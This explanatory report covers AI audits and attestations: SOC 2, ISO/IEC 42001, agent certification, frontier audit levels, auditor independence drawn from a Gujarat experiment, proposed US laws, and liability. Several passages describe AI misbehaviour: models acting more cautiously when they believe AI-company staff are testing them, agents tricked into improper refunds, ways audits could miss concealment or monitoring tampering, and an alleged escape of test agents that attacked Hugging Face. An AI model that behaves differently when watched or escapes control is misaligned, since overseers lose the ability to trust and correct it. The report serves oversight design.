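A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months. For example, a company that requires staff to log in with a second device could get a clean type 1 report even if half of them stopped doing so a week later. A type 2 auditor would have a good chance of noticing that they had stopped.

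ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to decide which activities its management system covers, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and audit itself. A certifier checks the documents, then visits to see whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The standard doesn't set a limit on how dangerous a model may be, so two certified developers could make opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

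A technical evaluation examines the model itself. Evaluators might ask it to write working attack code with its safety filters on and then off. The results apply to the version they tested and depend on how well they designed the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably capture what assessors want to measure.

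| | Who issues it | What they examined | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 type 1 | CPA firm | Design of controls on one date | Whether staff followed them |
| SOC 2 type 2 | CPA firm | Design and operation of controls over a period | How the company's models behave |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | The organisation's system for managing AI | Whether a particular model is dangerous |
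| Model evaluation | Testing organisation or the developer | One model's behaviour in chosen tests | Whether the company releases that version with the same safeguards |

### Who checks the certifiers?

Schellman, an American assessment firm, issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Anthropic announced in January 2025. Schellman was accredited by ANAB, the American body that assesses certifiers. A customer who doubts Anthropic's certificate can check that Schellman is on ANAB's list, but this shows only that Schellman was competent to do the work.

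ANAB granted its first accreditation for this standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, another certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI, was not yet final. According to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*, the British standards body BSI warned of a shortage of qualified auditors and said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, many of them AI developers. ISO/IEC 42006 applies only to bodies that certify management systems, so a firm that tests chatbots and calls its report an audit doesn't have to meet it.

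CPAs who issue SOC 2 reports don't need this kind of accreditation. State boards license them, and another CPA firm reviews a sample of each firm's work, normally every three years. An April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast discusses technology vendors that promise "fast and easy" reports, so readers should look up the firm that signed the report.

### Reading a clean report

Suppose a hospital group wants to use a chatbot from Pellworth AI, a fictional developer that trains its own models. In December 2026 the group asks for evidence of Pellworth's security and receives a SOC 2 type 2 report with an "unqualified", or clean, opinion.

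The report includes Pellworth's description of the system, which consists of the website, the programming interface and the database that stores customers' conversations. These parts make up the system boundary. The cluster of chips on which Pellworth trains its models and the team that tests the models for dangerous capabilities are outside it, so the auditor had no duty to examine either.

The audit period runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, and Pellworth released a new model in November, after it ended. Companies often cover such gaps with a letter saying that nothing important has changed, but auditors do not check these letters.

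Pellworth chose the criteria for security and confidentiality and left out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. That category would have come closest to the hospital's worry about wrong answers, but even then the auditor would not have judged the medical advice.

A table near the end of the report lists the auditor's tests and the exceptions, or cases where a control failed. Of 25 former employees in the sample, two still had working accounts after the 24-hour limit. At that rate, about 14 of the 180 people who left that year would have had their accounts closed late. The opinion doesn't mention the two exceptions. The auditor kept it clean because logs showed that nobody had used the two accounts, and because Pellworth had other controls that would have caught an intruder.

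Pellworth rents servers, and its report leaves out the controls at the cloud provider's data centres, so the hospital needs the provider's own report for those. Pellworth also lists controls that customers must operate, such as cancelling access keys when their staff leave. If the hospital fails to cancel a key, an intruder could use it without any of Pellworth's controls failing.

Everything in the report can be true even if Pellworth's most valuable asset is badly protected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "boundary mismatch" for cases where a company secures its public product well but leaves its training systems or stored model weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without Pellworth's filters or monitoring. According to the paper, thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least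 two frontier AI companies.

Pellworth could widen the boundary under today's rules by including the training cluster in its description and paying the auditor to test who can reach the weights. Its safety tests would be harder to include because the SOC 2 criteria weren't written for them. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes proposed changes that would add "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, training data, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in that data) and attempts to manipulate a model through its prompts. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027.

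Under the current criteria, points of focus are guidance on what to consider, and a company doesn't have to satisfy each one. If that continues, an auditor could consider data poisoning and still never see Pellworth's training data, because the cluster is outside the boundary. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports that the institute also wants to update the criteria for describing the system, and that change may matter more. A rule requiring AI developers to state prominently whether the description includes training, weight storage and safety testing would have warned the hospital.

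### What the leading companies hold

AI companies list their attestations on public "trust" pages. In 2025 Anthropic listed SOC 2 type 1 and type 2 reports, and certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. OpenAI had a SOC 2 type 2 report for its programming interface and the business versions of ChatGPT, and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Google and Microsoft held SOC 2 reports and both ISO certificates for cloud services through which they sell AI models. Companies add certificates often, so these lists are probably incomplete by now.

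The SOC 2 reports mainly cover products that businesses buy. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover model development, depending on the scope printed on it. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read a full SOC 2 report, so most people see only a logo on a website and can't learn which systems the audit covered, which criteria it used or what exceptions the auditor found.

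Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that OpenAI has also committed to outside audits of its security controls. These audits could help protect model weights from theft if the auditors examine the systems that store them.

### Testing AI agents every quarter

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

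AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Schellman, an AIUC-1 auditor, says that it collects the audit evidence while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. Testers try thousands of hostile scenarios modelled on real incidents and retest the agent every quarter. For example, a SOC 2 auditor might check that a company has a procedure for approving refunds, while an AIUC tester can try to trick the agent into paying a refund it shouldn't.

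Quarterly tests are a big improvement on an annual report, but agents change more often than once a quarter. If a company updates its agent every week, each quarterly test covers one version in 13. A sensible customer would ask whether changing the underlying model triggers a new test.

AIUC also has several roles that other schemes separate. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a process of about four to eight weeks in which AIUC's team looks for gaps in a client's safeguards and helps fix them. AIUC later tests the agent and decides on the certificate, and it accredits the auditors. International rules forbid certifiers of management systems to advise a client on building the system they certify. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an assessor who helped design the controls under review deserves scrutiny. Desai runs Schellman, which sells these assessments, and calls the joint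 offering promising.

AIUC's insurance business gives it a reason to test agents strictly, at least where their mistakes would cost it money.

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", and the company seeking a certificate chooses which of its agents to submit. A certificate for a customer-service agent is no evidence about the same company's coding agent. KPMG, which has had one of its own agents certified, lists other certificate holders including Harvey, which makes legal software, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. These firms are mostly operators, so the standard covers a group that New York's and California's frontier laws leave out.

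### Did the developer follow its own safety framework?

By May 2025, before California required it, 12 companies had published safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues propose that an outsider check whether a company follows its framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised such reviews. The reviewer would not judge whether the framework is strict enough.

The reviewer could read the framework and ask whether the company complied, or break the framework into controls, as a SOC 2 auditor would. If Pellworth's framework promises to test, before release, whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, the reviewer could ask for records showing that the team tested the final version, finished before the release date, and sent the results to someone with the power to delay the launch. Pellworth's SOC 2 audit doesn't cover these records, and the hospital couldn't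 get them from any certificate.

How much the review reveals depends on its design. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review happened, so a regulator would learn almost nothing. In the comprehensive version, technical experts join the accountants each year and examine internal reports, monitoring systems and code. The company publishes a summary and delays certain work until it complies in key areas.

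Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve behaviour as well as expose failures, and cite research showing that employees often perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. But a reviewer who can see how a frontier model is secured gives thieves another way to reach it. The paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Logging which files a reviewer opens and showing the most sensitive ones only on company premises would reduce this risk.

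### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. Besides boundary mismatch, they list three ways a correct finding can mislead. An auditor may test the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere, the company may change its filters after the test, or components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may behave differently once it can run software for hours.

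The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are the authors' loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, practice that differs from the documents, concealment |
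| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model's weights, training data, and any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
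| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout, chips, and sites visited without warning | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. They admit that some professions wouldn't call level 1 an audit, since the auditor still accepts most of what the company says. At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model under test is the one customers use. A level 2 audit would probably have shown whether Pellworth tested its November model before releasing it, but not whether Pellworth was training another model in secret.

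Level 3 addresses secret training through compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the use recorded in its logs. The accounts would have to be very accurate. A company with 50,000 Nvidia H100-class chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ training operations in a year. If the logs accounted for 97% of that, the missing 3% would be nearly 2 × 10²⁵, enough to train a model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Idle time and failed jobs could easily cause a gap that size, so an auditor would need detailed records of both.

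The paper estimated that level 2 would become feasible by the middle of 2026 and that, with significant investment, level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including AIUC, so they may be optimistic about what such audits can do. In September 2026, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous frontier audit.

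Access to more files may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited about 30 AI companies, said auditors primarily need access to people, so a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If he is right, auditing the largest developers could take up much of the supply of qualified auditors.

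A model's behaviour can also depend on who is testing it. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to, and tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's work when it doesn't think anyone is checking. Steinhardt objects that sampling finds problems only after they occur. An auditor would probably need to both test the model and sample its work, and sampling real use would mean reading customers' conversations.

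## How honest are auditors paid by the company they audit?

Pellworth chose and paid its own auditor, as real developers do when they buy a SOC 2 report or a certificate. The auditor wants to keep its client. If the report lists too many failures, Pellworth can hire another auditor next year, and other companies may hear that this one is difficult. But professional pride and the fear of exposure encourage honesty. There is little evidence on how these pressures balance in AI audits, but researchers have measured this in audits of factories in western India.

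### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, introduced yearly audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid a certified private firm, which had to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

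These safeguards didn't work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $500 at the time), so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

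The regulator let the researchers try different rules on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to use an auditor that the researchers picked at random from the firms that had volunteered. A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges, which never competed for these plants' business, then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

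Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of readings at those plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 41% within it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have reported numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

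Under the old rules, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

Of the 34 audit firms working in 2010, 15 had plants under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more truthfully where the plant had not hired them. The difference therefore can't be explained just by more honest firms volunteering for the new system. This is the most useful result for designing AI audits, because it suggests that the client relationship caused much of the false reporting and that replacing the auditors would not have been enough.

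A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

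The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that tying pay to accuracy itself helped. The new rules also did nothing about the roughly 30% of plants that failed to submit an audit each year.

### Auditors of listed companies

Companies listed on American stock markets pay their auditors too, but the PCAOB, a regulator Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, re-checks some of the work. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits they examined, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. These rates probably overstate how common the problem is, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. A company's accounts may also be correct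 even if its auditor had too little evidence to vouch for them.

Occasionally an auditor does hardly any of the work. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shut down BF Borgers, a Colorado firm that audited hundreds of listed companies. The SEC found that its staff had copied papers from clients' previous audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. Some of the papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. The failures affected more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing listed companies.

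BF Borgers was registered with the PCAOB and open to inspection throughout. Its clients' investors could have looked it up and found nothing obviously wrong. The fraud came to light because an authority could demand the firm's working papers and compare them with earlier ones. If a private AI auditor copied last year's test results into this year's report, most customers would see only the report, not the working papers behind it.

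Re-checking audits more often should deter dishonest reports better than raising penalties. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for another five years. If an unfavourable report raised the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, honesty would cost the firm an average of $1 million. If a dishonest report had only a 2% chance of being discovered, discovery would have to cost the firm at least $50 million to remove the financial incentive to lie. With a 20% chance, $5 million would be enough. Many audit firms couldn't pay $50 million, so raising the penalty would have little effect on them, but a one-in-five chance of a re-check would affect their decisions.

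### Who chooses, pays and re-checks in AI?

Most AI audit schemes that governments adopted or proposed in 2026 let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely | The plant and the regulator |
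| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Engineering colleges, a fifth of readings | The plant and the regulator |
| Accounts of listed US companies | A committee of the company's board | The company | PCAOB, a selection of audits | Investors get the opinion |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Not specified | A committee of the developer's board |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Not specified in the act's summary | The public, under the act's publication rules |
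| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill), largest developers | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | The government can order a repeat | The government in full, the public with redactions |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They committed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess those controls. The White House published the first deadlines in early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company has until 31 December to hire an auditor and form an internal team that monitors model safety. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

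All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they need to judge companies against. Each company will write its own standards, and an auditor who starts in January will probably spend the first weeks discussing what they should be. That makes it harder for the auditor to judge the standards impartially later.

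Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require any frontier developer whose revenue passed $500 million the year before to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Neither New York nor California requires this. The act passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

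Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. The change is real, because an outside auditor will have the right to see records and must report on them. But a developer with an undemanding safety framework could pass such an audit every year.

### The federal bill

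Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. It deals with conflicts of interest in much more detail than the accord. The bill would require an annual compliance audit of any developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would therefore cover a heavily funded start-up that New York's $500 million revenue test leaves out.

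The developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and could not make any payment depend on the results. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, although the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises without taking notes. The lead auditor would sign the report, which would name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

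The ban on result-based pay wouldn't remove the main pressure found in Gujarat. Plants there didn't need to offer a bonus for a good report, because they could hire a different auditor the following year. The bill also doesn't limit how many years one auditor can serve the same developer. American accounting law has a similar gap. After Enron, three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

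Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an "independent verification organisation" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework and precautions were adequate and whether the developer followed them. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which leaves much to the verifier's judgement.

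Some provisions for these verifiers resemble the rules that worked in Gujarat:

- The verifier would send each report, at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment. The developer couldn't negotiate over a draft report before the government saw the final one, unless the verifier had shared it informally.
- The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings.
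- A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It would keep the licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't carry out.

The risk to their licences gives verifiers a reason to report bad news, as the accuracy bonus did for auditors in Gujarat. This incentive would probably be weaker, because a pollution auditor learned within a year how its readings compared with the colleges', while a verifier could approve weak safeguards for many years before anything went wrong. The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Regular repeat assessments would make up for some of this, but the bill only allows the Under Secretary to order them and sets no minimum number.

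To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. Yet its fees would come from the companies that meet the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds, and there are probably fewer than ten. A verifier with three equal clients would lose a third of this income if one left. The bill seems designed with this risk in mind, since it would have GAO, Congress's audit office, report every year on whether the verifiers are really independent.

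OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. It had already endorsed the Illinois act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Large developers may gain from a federal law because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in areas such as third-party auditing, and that this clause is aimed at the New York, California and Illinois laws. If Congress passed the bill soon, the Illinois audits might never begin.

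It may not pass soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### Who counts as a qualified auditor?

Desai argues that the White House accord has a serious gap because it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep its promise by hiring a team of engineers for a year, and another by paying for a short review of documents. Readers of the two reports might not know the difference. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of business relationships, published methods, and an independent review of the assessors' own work.

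Desai's firm, Schellman, is already accredited, so a rule requiring accreditation would bring it work and shut out some of its rivals. Established accounting firms would gain in the same way. Strict entry rules can raise prices without improving quality, as they have in several licensed occupations, and Desai herself warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller developers. These concerns are a reason for someone other than the existing firms to write the qualifications, though they don't rebut the point about definitions.

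States have begun work on rules for AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes two California measures. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

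California's register would at least let customers find out who signed a report and let the state remove an auditor from the market. Registration alone would not show that an auditor could test a model, and BF Borgers was on a register too. The register's value will depend on the standards the working groups write and on whether the state examines any audits.

The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on some of them, compares AI auditors with the accounting firms that put their reputations behind large companies' accounts. It points to Arthur Andersen, which signed off Enron's books and then collapsed. Reputation restrains a firm whose thousands of clients all care whether its audits are trusted. It is a less reliable restraint when the clients want a lenient auditor. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency could bring in business, and it seems to have done so for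 13 years before the experiment.

There is still a good case for starting audits before everyone agrees on definitions. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside auditors before federal law required them in the 1930s, so the law could draw on an existing profession. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues similarly want California to build its capacity for evaluation now, so that later policy has better evidence. Early audits of frontier models will show which records are useful, how long the work takes and where companies resist.

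Experience teaches auditors how to do the work, but it doesn't give them a reason to report what they find, as Gujarat's experienced auditors showed. The accord's first audits would be much more useful if the companies agreed now to publish each audit's scope, the auditor's name and fee, and the number of people and weeks involved. Regulators could then compare the audits and base a minimum standard on the better ones.

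### Auditors who work inside the company

Thorough auditing can weaken an auditor's independence. Krywko reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to what the company's own risk teams have and the right to publish their findings.

Chiodo wants auditors to have access to people above all, but expects those based inside a company to make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a retired law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". They have a point, but an auditor could hardly question a developer's engineers for months without getting to know them.

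The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors full time at each nuclear power plant and moves them to another site after seven years at most. The plants' owners cover much of the cost through fees, but the commission chooses the inspectors and decides whether to promote them. An AI auditor could work inside a company on similar terms, but with a much shorter stay because the models change quickly.

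Amodei's proposal would also let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving this right defeats the purpose. Some redaction is surely necessary, since a full account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief, but someone other than the company could decide what to redact. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would see verifiers' reports in full, and federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that looked too broad. The board committee is the only reader identified so far for the accord's audits.

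### Could the Gujarat rules work for AI?

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy. New York already charges its registered developers for the cost of oversight, and the FRONTIER Act would charge fees for federal registration. A legislature could add the cost of audits to either fee and have the regulator pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, a trivial expense for a company with billions in revenue.

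Re-checking may be easier than it was in Gujarat. Smoke changes from day to day, so the colleges had to visit soon after the auditor. A saved AI model doesn't change, so a second team could repeat a test months later, as long as the developer had kept the weights, test questions and settings. If an auditor falsified five of 50 test results and a second team repeated ten tests chosen at random, the team would have about a 69% chance of repeating at least one of the five. A result just below the threshold at which a company must add safeguards would be worth repeating even if it wasn't chosen.

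This works for test scores but much less well for judgements. Two competent teams could run the same test, get the same score and still disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate. A regulator who compared their conclusions couldn't easily tell a dishonest auditor from one with a different opinion.

Random assignment is the hardest to copy. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms doing fairly standard work, whereas AI developers have different systems that very few organisations could examine. A developer might also reasonably object to an auditor that consults for a competitor. A regulator could instead choose the auditor from a licensed pool, let the developer reject one candidate for a stated reason, and fix the length of the appointment in advance. The developer then couldn't dismiss an auditor for reporting bad news, which matters more than choosing the auditor at random.

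### Too few people who can judge the models

All of these schemes need people who understand frontier models but don't depend on the companies that build them. Most people with the right skills work for those companies, used to, or could earn far more by joining one. An auditor who hopes to work at a developer next year has a conflict of interest even if a central fund pays for the audit.

AI auditing is a small field, and people move between auditors, developers and regulators. Since *Trust but Verify* was written, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' safety reports, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. This is no criticism of them, and someone who has worked on both sides may well be a better auditor. A rule excluding everyone with recent ties to a developer would leave few candidates. A milder rule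 in American accounting law normally makes a listed company wait a year before hiring a member of its audit team into a senior financial job. A similar waiting period for AI auditors would reduce the temptation to please a future employer without excluding developers' former employees altogether.

The number of people needed isn't large. If seven developers each needed 20 specialists all year, the total would be 140, fewer than work in some single departments at the largest AI companies. The schemes handle the shortage differently. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for all of it, so one expert in biological weapons could serve several verifiers. Its duty to retain a verifier would begin only a year after the government had licensed one with room for a client, so the duty would never start if nobody qualified.

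Illinois has given developers and auditors 18 months from the signing to prepare for a fixed date of January 2028. If there are too few qualified auditors by then, developers will still have to hire somebody, and firms with little technical skill will have a strong incentive to call themselves AI auditors. The state could reduce that risk by publishing minimum qualifications during 2027.

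## What happens when an attestation is false?

A developer that writes its own safety framework and pays its own auditor will be tempted to exaggerate, and fear of the consequences may be all that stops it. When an attestation is false, legal action can target whoever made the statement or whoever vouched for it. Someone who lies can go to prison, but an auditor who was only careless is often not liable to the people harmed by its mistake.

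### Lying to the government

In the United States it is a crime to lie to the federal government, even when not under oath. *18 U.S. Code § 1001* applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement, or uses a document they know to contain one, in a matter within federal jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is normally five years. A statement is material if it could influence an official's decision, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone believed it. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of James Brogan, a union officer who had answered "no" when federal agents asked whether he had taken money from an employer.

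A buyer who signs a false end-use statement for the Commerce Department is therefore taking a legal risk, at least if American police can reach them. The founder of an anonymous Delaware company takes little such risk, because the certificate they affirm under penalty of perjury requires so few facts that there is hardly anything to lie about.

Penalties for false export paperwork can be light. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a man whose false filings helped smuggle stolen vehicles got six months of home confinement, two years of probation and a $4,000 fine. M&M Wireless and its owners, who made false statements to undervalue their exports, got a three-year export ban, which the bureau suspended in full, and had to take a training course.

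### Executives who sign the accounts

Prosecutors have to prove that a particular person knew a statement was false, which is hard in a large company where each manager relies on someone else's figures. After the Enron fraud, Congress tried to stop executives from using this as an excuse by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that reports to the SEC must sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report, stating that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have recently evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certification of the accounts faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation was wilful.

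Signing a false attestation doesn't prove that the signer knew it was false. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy. Four years later a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof was lower, ordered him to pay $2.9 billion.

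For a listed AI developer, these certifications cover safety only if the company discusses it in its reports to investors. If an annual report falsely stated that the company tests every model before release, and this mattered to investors, the company's executives would have certified a false statement. The certifications don't cover the safety framework on the company's website. If a senior official had to sign off each model's release, as a qualified person does for medicines, the law would need a similar penalty for signing falsely.

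### California's ban on false safety claims

SB 53 covers those website statements. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

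Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large developers and only in a lawsuit by the attorney general. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the changes.

California can also use older law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites the state's unfair-competition law and a nuisance statute. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, and that in July 2026 hundreds of its agents escaped and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the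 attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

These are allegations. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says it published technical reports and notified the affected organisations, and the state wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the amount for each. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000, but a court might count misleading statements by how many people they reached. In a 2020 case about misleading marketing of pelvic implants, a California judge counted about 275,000 violations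 by Johnson & Johnson and set the penalty at $344 million, which an appeals court later cut to $302 million.

### Which attestations have the law behind them?

Many of the attestations that AI regulators might borrow are statements to private companies, so lying about them is mainly a matter of contract.

| Statement | Who receives it | What a liar risks |
|---|---|---|
| Details in a company register | A registrar | Charges for perjury or false filing |
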